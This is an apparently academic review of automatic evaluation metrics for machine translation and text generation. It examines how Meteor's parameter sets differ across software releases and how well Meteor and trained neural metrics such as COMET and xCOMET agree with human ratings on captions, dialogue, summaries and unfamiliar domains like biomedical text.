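Salvin and Hingmire suspect that the writing system contributes to COMET's differences between languages. They took translations into five Indian languages, rewrote them in Latin letters, and kept the original ratings. The COMET score of one error-free Malayalam translation fell from 94.4 to 56.2. They attribute this to the tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces before the encoder reads it and leaves less information in each piece of the rewritten text. The experiment shows that script can affect COMET, but not how much of the difference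 between languages in their usual scripts is due to it, and nobody rated the rewritten versions.

Rescaling can make scores more comparable across languages. Salvin and Hingmire ranked the scores within each language and script, then replaced each score with the one at the same rank in a shared distribution. Agreement over the pooled data rose from 0.300 to 0.399. Agreement within each language stayed the same because this rescaling preserves the order of the scores.

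The method assumes that translation quality is distributed similarly in every group. The data partly guaranteed this, since each translation appeared in both scripts with the same rating. If a system's Hindi translations really are worse than its Malayalam ones, the rescaling hides the difference.

*XQ-MEval* avoids that assumption by estimating the mean and spread of each language's scores from translations with known numbers of inserted errors. Standardising scores with these values raised COMET's Kendall correlation on single translations, pooled over nine languages, from 0.42 to 0.48, and MetricX's from 0.38 to 0.41. Both tests used the inserted errors, so the gain on real translations depends on whether real mistakes affect metric scores in the same way.

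## Does a metric tuned on translation work for other tasks?

Researchers have reused Meteor to score image captions, chatbot replies, summaries and sentences generated from data. Most direct tests of this practice date from 2010 to 2020, when systems were much weaker than they are now. But researchers still borrow metrics. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. They found that BLEU and ROUGE (a family of word-overlap metrics designed for summaries) still served as main indicators of quality, usually alongside newer metrics. BLEU was the most frequent automatic metric even for dialogue. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, and one of the 22 recurring concerns they list is that metrics agree poorly with human judgements when the task changes.

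### Which Meteor?

Common software applies two quite different sets of parameters under the name Meteor.

| Software | α | β | γ | δ | Kinds of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java release, English default | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Exact, stem, synonym, paraphrase |
| COCO caption toolkit | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Same, since it runs the Java program |
| NLTK | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 | None | Exact, stem, synonym |

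The default parameters in the Java version of Meteor were tuned to translation rankings. Denkowski's manual also lists parameter sets for adequacy and HTER, but users have to select them. According to pycocoevalcap's *Evaluation codes for MS COCO caption generation*, Meteor is included in the toolkit for COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Chen's wrapper in that toolkit runs the Java program with its English settings and passes no parameters, so captions are scored with the defaults tuned to translation rankings.

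NLTK, a Python library for language processing, has its own version of Meteor. Its documentation cites Lavie and Agarwal's 2007 paper, but its three default parameters are the hand-chosen values from 2004, not the tuned values from that paper. Hugging Face's popular "evaluate" library calls NLTK with the same three values. A poor result from either library with default settings is therefore not evidence against Meteor's tuned parameters.

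The difference in scores is large. The sample run in Denkowski's manual gives a system score of 0.32. Removing that run's paraphrase matches (15% of the total), keeping the number of chunks the same and applying NLTK's values raises the score to about 0.57. Someone who copied a rival's score from a paper that used one program and computed their own with the other could report a large improvement that doesn't exist.

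The two sets of values can also rank outputs differently. In this example, two 20-word outputs share words with a 20-word reference. All matches are exact, and content and function words match at the same rate, so δ has no effect.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched words | 16 | 14 |
| Chunks | 8 | 2 |
| Score, Java values | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Score, NLTK values | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Two Meteor scores are comparable only if they come from the same program with the same settings, references and text preparation. Readers often can't check this. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found that authors named the software library for only 34.2% of the metrics in papers at INLG, a text generation conference, and 42.6% at ACL, a larger conference.

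*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.meteor*, a documentation page for the audio-captioning toolkit aac-metrics, gives the right Java parameters but lists the match weights as 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8, where Denkowski's sample run has 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. This doesn't affect the toolkit's default scores, because the toolkit leaves the weights to the Java program, but anyone who copied the listed weights into another program would get a different metric.

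### How many answers are acceptable?

The source sentence limits what a translator can write. Someone captioning a photograph has more choice, and someone replying in a conversation has even more. Two studies show how well Meteor works as this choice increases.

*Comparing Automatic Evaluation Measures for Image Description* (Elliott and Keller, 2014) applied Meteor 1.4 to image captions with its default translation parameters. One dataset, Flickr8K, has 1,000 test photographs with five human-written captions each. A retrieval system had picked existing captions for each photograph, and three experts had scored each caption's fit from 1 to 4. The other dataset has 101 photographs with three references each. Programs had described the photographs by filling in sentence templates, and crowd workers had rated the descriptions from 1 to 5.

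*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) studied dialogue, using 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical support. Each conversation had five possible replies: one from each of three systems, one written by a person, and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues kept the ratings of 23 of them.

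The table gives segment-level Spearman correlations. BLEU is the usual version, smoothed so that single sentences don't all score zero. The two studies used different variants of ROUGE.

| | Flickr8K captions | Template captions | Twitter replies | Ubuntu replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References per output | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meteor | 0.524 | 0.233 | 0.189 | 0.063 |
| ROUGE | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.124 | 0.054 |
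| BLEU | 0.429 | 0.177 | 0.342 | 0.122 |

Meteor agreed best with the raters on both sets of captions, so here a metric tuned on translation did beat the untuned ones. The Flickr8K figure may overstate agreement for all the metrics, though. Elliott and Keller point out that the system retrieved its captions from a pool that included the references, so some of its outputs may have been exact copies of a reference.

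Results for whole captioning systems are also moderate. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) reports Pearson correlations of 0.606 and 0.594 between Meteor and two human measures for 12 entries to a 2015 COCO competition. With 12 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.606 runs from about 0.05 to 0.88. The human judgements and the metric scores also came from different photographs, because the reference captions for the photographs that people judged were not public.

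Neither of Meteor's correlations on dialogue is significantly different from zero. With 100 replies per dataset, the confidence interval for Twitter is roughly −0.01 to 0.37, so a modest correlation is still possible. Scores from two random halves of the raters correlated at about 0.95, so noisy ratings can't explain the low figures. Liu and colleagues also chose sources of replies that covered the quality range almost evenly, which rules out too little variation in quality as the reason.

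The more likely explanation is that a good reply need not resemble the reference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one speaker suggests going to the cinema. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes "something active", while the system's reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies make sense, but they share no words.

A simple model shows how quickly this destroys a correlation. Suppose half of all outputs are acceptable. An acceptable output scores 1 if it has the same wording as a reference and 0 otherwise, and an unacceptable output always scores 0. If an acceptable output matches a reference with probability q, the correlation between score and acceptability is

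r = √(q / (2 − q)).

With K equally likely acceptable wordings and n references written independently, q = 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

| Acceptable wordings | r, one reference | r, five references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Real outputs partially overlap with the references, so the model underestimates the score of any one sentence. But it shows why five references can make a metric usable on a fairly constrained task and hardly help on an open one.

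### When most outputs are good

Liu and colleagues expected word overlap to work better when a system only has to put given facts into words, because there are fewer ways to word them. They said this still had to be tested, and Novikova, Dušek and colleagues did so a year later in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017). Their systems turned structured data about restaurants and hotels, such as a name, an area and a price range, into sentences. Three crowd workers rated each of 2,460 outputs from 1 to 6 for informativeness (whether it gave all the facts), naturalness, and quality (grammar and fluency).

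These are Meteor's segment-level Spearman correlations. The last two columns pool the datasets and separate outputs rated 1 or 2 from the rest.

| Rating | Cambridge restaurants | San Francisco hotels | San Francisco restaurants | Bad outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Quality | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

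So the more constrained task didn't produce better agreement between metrics and human ratings. Disagreement between raters probably isn't the main cause, because Meteor did best on the Cambridge data, where raters agreed least about informativeness (an intraclass correlation of 0.16, against 0.41 and 0.35 on the other two datasets).

When outputs were split by rating, Meteor could tell terrible sentences from poor ones on informativeness, but was little use for separating adequate sentences from excellent ones. About 79% of outputs were rated good for informativeness and no more than 7% were bad, so the overall correlation mostly reflects the part of the scale where Meteor is weak. An output that leaves out the facts must also leave out the reference's words for them, but one that includes the facts may word them differently. In one case, raters gave full marks to "well there is a hotel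 with internet access called the donatello", but every word-overlap metric scored it very low because the reference was "the donatello has internet".

This problem is probably worse now that few systems write bad sentences. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have largely dropped fluency and informativeness as criteria in human evaluations of dialogue, probably because current models nearly always do well on both.

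Averaging scores over whole systems helped with informativeness but not with quality. Novikova and colleagues compared two systems on each dataset. By their published averages, Meteor gave the more informative system the higher score on all three datasets, but it favoured the system with the higher quality rating on only one, where the ratings differed by just 0.01.

More references didn't clearly help either. The Cambridge data has two references per input, and the San Francisco data has more than five on average. Novikova and colleagues suggest that almost any output will match one of many references. Crowd workers wrote the references, and some contain errors such as "does not allow childs", so an output can gain credit by repeating a mistake. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as sentence length and kinds of message, so this is only one possible explanation.

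### Should an output cover the reference?

Meteor's translation parameters strongly favour recall. This hardly affects rankings of translations, which are usually about as long as their references. Captions and replies vary more in length, so the weight on recall (α) matters more for them.

Suppose a 12-word reference caption describes a scene in detail. A short caption has 8 words and shares 6 with the reference, and a long one has 14 words and shares 7. At α = 0.85, Fmean is 0.53 for the short caption and 0.57 for the long one. At α = 0.15, the scores are 0.70 and 0.51. A short caption can be entirely correct while omitting details that the reference mentions, so the lower α may better match raters who care only about correctness. Elliott and Keller's raters judged whether a caption was correct, but nobody appears to have tested whether a lower α would have matched their judgements better.

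Recall suits summaries better, because a summary should include the important points and the reference is one person's selection of them. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared many metrics on summaries of news articles. According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), the dataset contains 1,700 summaries from 17 systems, and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each summary had 11 references.

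The next table gives system-level Kendall correlations. BERTScore compares words by their representations in a language model. Density measures how much a summary copies long passages from the article.

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
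| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Length of summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Meteor has the highest correlation with fluency of the metrics Fabbri and colleagues tested, and is close to the best on consistency. These system-level figures aren't comparable with the segment-level ones for captions and dialogue.

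Recall seems to matter for this task. The two BERTScore versions in the table use the same word representations, but the precision version is useless for measuring consistency, while the recall version is among the best metrics for it. BLEU, which is based on precision, also does badly. Meteor weights recall more heavily than precision, which probably suited this task by luck.

Meteor's high correlation with consistency may come from rewarding copying. Density, which measures how much a summary copies from the article, predicts consistency slightly better than Meteor and uses no reference. Systems that copy rarely get facts wrong, and their summaries may also share more words with references based on the same article. In that case, the correlation would disappear if accurate systems started to use their own words.

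With 17 systems, a Kendall correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.18 when there is no real association. Meteor's correlation of 0.24 for coherence could therefore occur without any real relationship, and its differences from ROUGE-1 could easily be due to chance.

The references can be poor. The experts gave one published reference only 2.0 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance. It included an invitation to "click here" for more football news. A metric that rewards coverage of this reference will penalise a system for leaving that invitation out.

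### When tuned weights do harm

None of these studies compares tuned and untuned versions of the same metric. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Surface Realization* (Espinosa, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2010) comes closest. It tested TER, which gives every edit the same weight, and TER-Plus with weights its developers had fitted to translation adequacy.

The task was to produce an English sentence from a representation of its grammar and meaning. Two judges rated 2,114 outputs for adequacy and fluency. Most came from two generation systems, OpenCCG and XLE. Espinosa and colleagues made the rest by replacing a noun or verb in a newspaper sentence with a synonym from WordNet. These are segment-level Spearman correlations with the adequacy ratings.

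| Outputs | TER | TER-Plus, adequacy costs | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCCG | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| XLE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| WordNet substitutions | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

With all outputs pooled, the tuned costs did clearly worse than no tuning. The gap is larger than in any single group, which suggests that the tuned metric scored the groups wrongly relative to each other. In both sets of adequacy costs that Snover and colleagues published, swapping a word for a WordNet synonym has a cost of zero, so the tuned metric gives the substituted sentences almost perfect scores. The judges gave these sentences a mean adequacy of only 3.66, against 4.16 for the two generation systems, because many synonyms had the wrong sense, such as "wage story" for "wage floor". Meteor also gives synonyms most or all of the credit for an exact match, and its pooled correlation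 is low too.

When a machine translation contains a synonym of a reference word, it is usually because the system was translating the same source word, so it is reasonable for a metric not to penalise synonyms. In this dataset, a third kind of output consisted entirely of synonyms that a program had chosen with little regard to meaning. The best penalty for a synonym depends on why synonyms appear in the outputs, and the reason here was different from the usual one in translation.

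Comparing whole systems in pairs doesn't show the same harm. The judges' ratings differed significantly for five pairs. TER ordered two of them correctly, its tuned version three, and Meteor four, but five pairs are too few to rank the metrics.

Espinosa and colleagues also looked for the causes of TER-Plus's ranking errors in the 50 sentences where it made the most. Differences in punctuation affected 17 sentences, and agreement errors such as "we needs" affected 14. They expected better edit costs to help with both, since the metric penalised comma differences too heavily and grammatical errors too lightly. Harmless changes of word order (moved adverbs, moved phrases and reordered lists) made up 36 of the recorded causes. New costs can't fix these, because the metric can't distinguish acceptable moves from unacceptable ones with a single reference.

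### Could retuning repair Meteor?

The same distinction applies to Meteor. Its score depends only on the lengths of the output and the reference, the numbers and kinds of matched words, and the number of chunks. Two outputs with the same counts get the same score at every parameter setting.

Against the reference "she gave the answers to students", the paraphrase "she gave students the answers" and the ungrammatical "the answers students she gave" both have the same five matched words in three chunks. They therefore get the same score whatever the values of α, β, γ and δ. An output with no matched words always scores 0. In one of Elliott and Keller's examples, experts gave the top score to the caption "A man is attempting a stunt with a bicycle", which has no match in the reference "Bmx biker Jumps off of ramp" unless the paraphrase table connects them.

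Retuning can help only where good and bad outputs have different counts and the old parameters weight those counts wrongly. This is true of synonym matches that carry no penalty, and it might be true of a high α for captions. Retuning has little to offer for open dialogue. BLEU, ROUGE, Meteor and three metrics based on word representations all weight the evidence differently, yet none of them exceeded a Spearman correlation of 0.36 on Twitter or reached significance on Ubuntu. Novikova and colleagues similarly found that the correlations of most word-based metrics didn't differ significantly from each other.

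Improving the reference may raise a metric's correlation with human judgements more than changing its parameters does. Espinosa and colleagues had their judges correct each faulty output and used the corrected version as the reference. Meteor's correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for adequacy and from 0.51 to 0.62 for fluency, with no change to its parameters. Part of this gain is circular, because the judges who wrote the corrections also gave the ratings, and an output they considered perfect became its own reference. The method also requires a person to check every output, which defeats the purpose of an automatic metric.

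No published study seems to have refitted Meteor's parameters to ratings from one of these other tasks. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) notes that image captioning still has no standard parameter values. Meteor's Java release includes the program that searches for the best values, so a researcher would need only outputs, references and ratings in the right format.

The nearest substitute is to leave each metric unchanged and tune how several are combined. *MetaMetrics* (2024) does this for summaries, question answering and captions, among other tasks. For these three, it fits the combination on 30% of each collection of ratings and tests it on the other 70%. This is only a mild test of generalisation, because both parts come from the same collection.

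Combined metrics have done less well in harder tests. Novikova and colleagues trained a combination of word-based and grammar-based metrics, which agreed closely with raters within one domain but not well enough across domains. *SummEval* includes a similar case, S³, which predicts human scores from ROUGE and related measures. Its developers trained it on ratings of weaker systems from earlier summarisation conferences.

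| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, not fitted | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| S³, fitted to older summaries | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

S³ uses ROUGE as one of its inputs and was fitted to ratings of summaries, yet on newer systems its scores agreed less with the experts' ratings than ROUGE-1's did on all four qualities. With 17 systems, any one of these gaps could be due to chance. Still, fitting a metric to the right task does not guarantee that it will beat a simple count of shared words once the systems change.

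## Do neural metrics trained on ratings work on unfamiliar text?

Refitting Meteor can only change how it weighs word matches, word order and length. A neural metric uses much more information from a text, so it can learn much more from human ratings, including patterns that hold only for the kind of text the raters saw. This section mainly covers COMET, one of the most commonly used metrics for translation.

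### How COMET turns text into a score

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from an encoder trained to predict hidden words. The encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) at every layer of the network. COMET takes a weighted average over the layers and then averages over the tokens, which gives one vector each for the source (s), the output (h) and the reference (r).

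COMET then joins several combinations of these into one long vector,

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and the bars mean absolute differences. If h starts with 0.9 and 0.2 and r starts with 0.8 and 0.6, then h ⊙ r starts with 0.72 and 0.12, and |h − r| starts with 0.1 and 0.4. The products and differences highlight where the output departs from the source or the reference.

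A small network called a regressor turns x into a predicted rating ŷ. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error over n human ratings yᵢ,

(1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)².

Rei and colleagues first trained only the regressor, then trained the encoder as well, at a lower learning rate to preserve what it had learned from unrated text. Later versions of their metric are often trained first on DA ratings and then on the scarcer MQM ratings.

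COMET has hundreds of millions of weights, compared with Meteor's handful of parameters. It can learn that "put off" means "postponed" without a paraphrase table, but its vectors also carry information about topic and style. If most legal texts in the training data had bad translations, COMET could reduce its error by giving low scores to anything that resembles a legal text. This would also reduce its error on held-out data from the same collection, but it would make the metric score good legal translations too low.

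Rei and colleagues' first results suggest that it matters whether the text is familiar. They trained three versions of their metric on different ratings and tested them on news translations from WMT 2019. The averages below, calculated from their published results, are segment-level Kendall correlations for translation from English into eight languages.

| Metric | Ratings used for training | Text rated | Correlation |
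|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | None | – | 0.359 |
| BERTScore, same encoder | None | – | 0.497 |
| COMET | 173,000 HTER scores | Information technology, life sciences | 0.503 |
| COMET | 12,000 MQM scores | Customer support chats | 0.521 |
| COMET | Rankings derived from DA | WMT news, 2017 and 2018 | 0.587 |

The two versions trained on other subject matter are only slightly better than BERTScore, which uses the same encoder but isn't trained on ratings. The version trained on earlier WMT news beats BERTScore by 0.09. But this version was also trained on the same kind of rating used in the test, and it has a different design that learns from pairs of translations, so we can't attribute the whole gap to subject matter.

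### ADEM

Dialogue researchers had tried a trained metric three years earlier. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained ADEM on human ratings of replies to Twitter conversations. With vectors c for the conversation, r for the reference reply and h for the reply being scored, ADEM computes

score = (cᵀMh + rᵀNh − α) / β,

where training sets the matrices M and N, and α and β are constants that fix the scale. ADEM agreed with raters much better than BLEU did, and the agreement extended to dialogue systems that Lowe and colleagues had left out of training.

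Two years later, in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found it easy to construct replies that the metric scored wrongly, sometimes just by reversing the word order. They connected the problem to the formula, which is linear in the reply's vector, h. For a given conversation and reference, the score depends only on how far h lies along a single direction, so a nonsensical reply can score well if its vector lies far enough in that direction.

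The original tests couldn't have revealed this, because no dialogue system in the data produced reversed sentences. Leaving one system out of training shows whether a metric works on another system of roughly the same kind, which is a much easier problem.

### The biomedical test

WMT's organisers were more optimistic. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) concluded from results on news, social media, e-commerce and chat that trained translation metrics were better than the alternatives and robust across different kinds of text.

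Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested fine-tuned metrics on translated abstracts of biomedical papers, which WMT's metric task had not covered. They took translations by 21 systems from an earlier WMT biomedical task and commissioned new reference translations, which other linguists checked and corrected. Linguists with medical experience then rated the systems' translations with MQM, producing about 25,000 judgements in 11 language pairs. Zouhar and colleagues kept roughly three quarters of these for testing.

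Because a metric's correlations on two datasets aren't directly comparable, Zouhar and colleagues measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. The table includes Prism, which scores an output by the probability a neural translation model assigns to it given either the reference or the source, and BLEURT, another trained metric. The leads are calculated from the published Kendall correlations.

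| Metric | Trained on ratings | WMT | Biomedical | Lead, WMT | Lead, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BLEU, chrF and TER | No | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | No | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, reference | No | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Prism, source | No | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |
| COMET 2021, DA | Yes | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2021, MQM | Yes | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
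| BLEURT | Yes | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |

All seven trained metrics in the study had a smaller lead on biomedical text, and their average lead fell from 0.145 to 0.051. The average lead of the three untrained neural metrics rose from 0.043 to 0.077, but this is entirely due to the version of Prism that uses the source. The leads of the other two stayed about the same or fell slightly.

COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text, with a correlation of 0.284 for the DA version, but its advantage was smaller than the WMT results suggested. For scoring medical translations in 2024, the DA version would have been a better choice than the MQM version, even though the MQM version came first on WMT text.

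### How solid is the result?

The comparison is valid only if BLEU, chrF and TER work equally well in both domains and a given difference in correlation means the same thing at different points on the scale. Zouhar and colleagues state both assumptions.

The first assumption looks doubtful. Between WMT and biomedical text, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The change in the lead of COMET's DA version therefore depends on the baseline. Its lead over BLEU alone falls from 0.175 to 0.071, but its lead over TER alone rises from 0.169 to 0.184.

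BERTScore may be a better baseline because it uses the same encoder as COMET. COMET's lead over it still falls, from 0.093 to 0.057 for the DA version and more steeply, from 0.112 to 0.022, for the MQM version.

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the biomedical data with a measure that gives credit for predicting ties. For English–Russian, BLEU was nearly 20 points more accurate than calling every pair a tie, but on WMT news it barely beat that baseline. The paper suggests that biomedical writing is more literal and formulaic, which suits a metric that counts matching words. For Chinese–English, no metric consistently beat calling every pair a tie, because so many translations had no marked errors. Across the biomedical data, 72% of segments were free of errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data.

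Biomedical text is also only one new domain, and it may not be an especially distant one. Zouhar and colleagues measured the overlap between two domains' English vocabularies as the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. The overlap with news was 0.359 for biomedical text and 0.349 for e-commerce, so by this measure WMT22 had already included a pair of domains at least as far apart. Differences in vocabulary therefore can't fully explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. The biomedical study also had different raters and systems, and it tested whether the trained metrics kept as large a lead, while the WMT22 organisers put more weight on whether they led at all.

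### Is the encoder or the training to blame?

COMET could do worse on biomedical text because its encoder represents medical language poorly, or because the human ratings it was trained on came from other kinds of text. Zouhar and colleagues tested both explanations by retraining COMET for English–German, Chinese–English and Russian–English.

Adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training data raised its correlation on biomedical text from 0.287 with no such ratings to 0.313 with 1,000 and 0.328 with 6,000. COMET's design can therefore cope with medical text. The first 1,000 ratings produced more than half of the total gain, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a small set.

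They then kept the ratings the same and trained the encoder further on unrated medical text. The encoder became better at predicting missing words in that text, and BERTScore's agreement with raters improved, but COMET's did not. The main obstacle therefore seems to be what COMET learns from ratings. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had improved COMET considerably for African languages by changing only the encoder. An encoder trained on little Igbo gives the regressor little useful information about Igbo text, whereas an encoder for English or German has already been trained on plenty of text that resembles a medical abstract.

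COMET was already a poor metric for biomedical text early in its WMT training. Its correlation on that text was 0.282 after one pass over the DA ratings and 0.270 after eight further passes over the MQM ratings, so stopping the training early wouldn't have closed the gap.

### Holding the raters and systems fixed

Schmidt and colleagues designed a more controlled comparison. Within each language pair, the same people rated translations by the same six systems in three domains: WMT news, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The logs belong to a company and are not public, so no metric could have been trained on them. The language pairs were English to German, Korean and Chinese, and none of the metrics used reference translations.

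At segment level, the trained metrics seemed to perform well on unfamiliar text. For English–Chinese, their average pairwise accuracy was 0.60 on news and 0.62 on the plant logs. Schmidt and colleagues then averaged several people's ratings of the same German translations to reduce the noise in single ratings, and measured pairwise accuracy again.

| Agreement | News, single ratings | News, averaged | Medicines, single ratings | Medicines, averaged |
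|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Between metrics and raters | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Averaging increased agreement among the raters by about the same amount in both domains. The metrics gained 0.06 on news but only 0.03 on the medicines documents, so noise had partly hidden their shortfall on unfamiliar text. Averaging the scores of four metrics didn't help, which suggests that the metrics tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among several trained metrics is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

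The gap is clearer for whole systems. On the plant logs, the raters' soft pairwise accuracy with each other was 0.96 or more, while the metrics mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.87. The six systems form only 15 pairs, and confidently reversing three of them would lower the score to 0.80. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the gap appeared in all three language pairs.

Some of the mistakes favoured particular systems. For German translations of the medicines documents, raters placed the commercial system DeepL well above the openly available X-ALMA, but the trained metrics reversed the order. This didn't happen for Korean or Chinese. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the metrics and X-ALMA may share more training data for German, though they didn't test this.

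### Does COMET react to the subject instead of the quality?

Schmidt and colleagues also found that trained metrics scored translations of the plant logs too low. On a common scale, the metrics' scores were on average 0.37 standard deviations below the raters'. The raters did rate these translations lower than the news translations (an average of 65, compared with 84), but the drop was larger in the metrics' scores.

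They examined this with xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks the words it classifies as errors. In the next table, precision is the share of xCOMET's marked text that a rater also marked, and recall is the share of the rater's marked text that xCOMET also marked.

| Domain | xCOMET precision | xCOMET recall | Second rater, precision | Second rater, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
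| Medicines documents | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Plant logs | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On the logs, xCOMET found most of the errors by marking a large part of the text. In a German translation of "Grease line is interrupted near the front end", it marked many words as wrong, while the raters marked only two.

When Schmidt and colleagues plotted xCOMET's internal vectors, the translations clustered by domain much more than by quality. We would expect this if COMET had learned to associate unusual text with bad translation, as in the legal example, but it isn't proof, because a network can encode the subject without using it in the score. The plant logs are also full of abbreviations and fragments, which a metric trained on edited prose could treat as errors.

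### Informal and creative translations

A trained metric's scores can also differ from readers' judgements of how a translation should sound. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had language models translate sentences with and without an instruction about the audience and tone. Without the instruction, the French translation of "I am glad that you agree" was stiff and used the formal "vous". With an instruction describing a sarcastic message between friends, the translation used the informal "tu" and a lighter tone.

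A language-model judge gave higher scores on average to translations made with instructions, except for some by the smallest model. But xCOMET's average score fell by 0.014 to 0.049, depending on the language, when instructions were used. For conversations and social media, the judge scored the translation made with instructions higher while xCOMET scored the one made without them higher in 21% to 50% of cases. For more formal text, this happened in closer to 10% of cases.

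Training on ratings is probably not the only cause. Scores from chrF++, which isn't fitted to ratings, also fell, by 3.7 to 11.1 points. Merx and colleagues note that the reference translations were rather formal, so any metric that compares outputs with them may penalise informal outputs. The judge was also given the instruction and xCOMET wasn't, so the two were partly measuring different things. Native speakers had checked the judge's ratings on 160 translations per language. Their assessments had correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 with the judge's ratings and 0.27 to 0.62 with xCOMET's scores.

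*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) found a similar result for Russian internet memes with three neural metrics that use no reference, so references can't explain it. The paper compared ways of translating the memes into English, including one that first gave the translation system an analysis of the meme. On average, the metrics' correlations with a human evaluator were near zero or negative. The metrics tended to rank translations made with the analysis among the worst and unaided ones among the best, the reverse of the human's order. They preferred translations that stayed close to the source wording, which is often the wrong way to translate a joke.

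### Adapting a metric to a new domain

Adding ratings from the new domain worked for biomedical text, but many organisations have no such ratings. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, reports that reference-free metrics improve when trained on data from the target domain, including artificially generated data. Translation companies can also use their staff's routine corrections of machine output as a substitute for ratings.

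In *LocQE*, Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) used such corrections to adapt COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, to localisation. Localisation is the translation of material such as software menus and product documentation for a particular market. On a company's own data, COMETKiwi was only slightly better than guessing at telling an editor's corrected version from the original machine translation.

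They turned each correction into two kinds of training data. The first was an artificial quality score, which measured the similarity between the machine's version and the corrected one with chrF++, with a further deduction for certain major errors. The second was a preference for the corrected version, with the loss

max(0, 0.02 − (x₊ − x₋)),

where x₊ and x₋ are the metric's scores for the corrected and original versions. If the corrected version scores 0.80 and the original 0.81, the loss is 0.03. It drops to zero once the corrected version leads by at least 0.02.

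Training on the company's preferences alone improved the choice between two versions, but squeezed all scores into such a narrow band that scores for different source texts were no longer comparable. Training on the artificial scores alone improved agreement across different texts, but made COMETKiwi worse at choosing between versions. Combining 10,000 scores with 5,000 preferences improved both agreement across texts and the choice between versions. Across the company's data and a public collection, metrics trained with preferences chose the corrected version 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points more often than before.

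But the adapted metric lost some general ability. Its results got worse in almost every setting on ACES, a large collection of many kinds of translation errors, so it makes sense to keep the original metric for other work.

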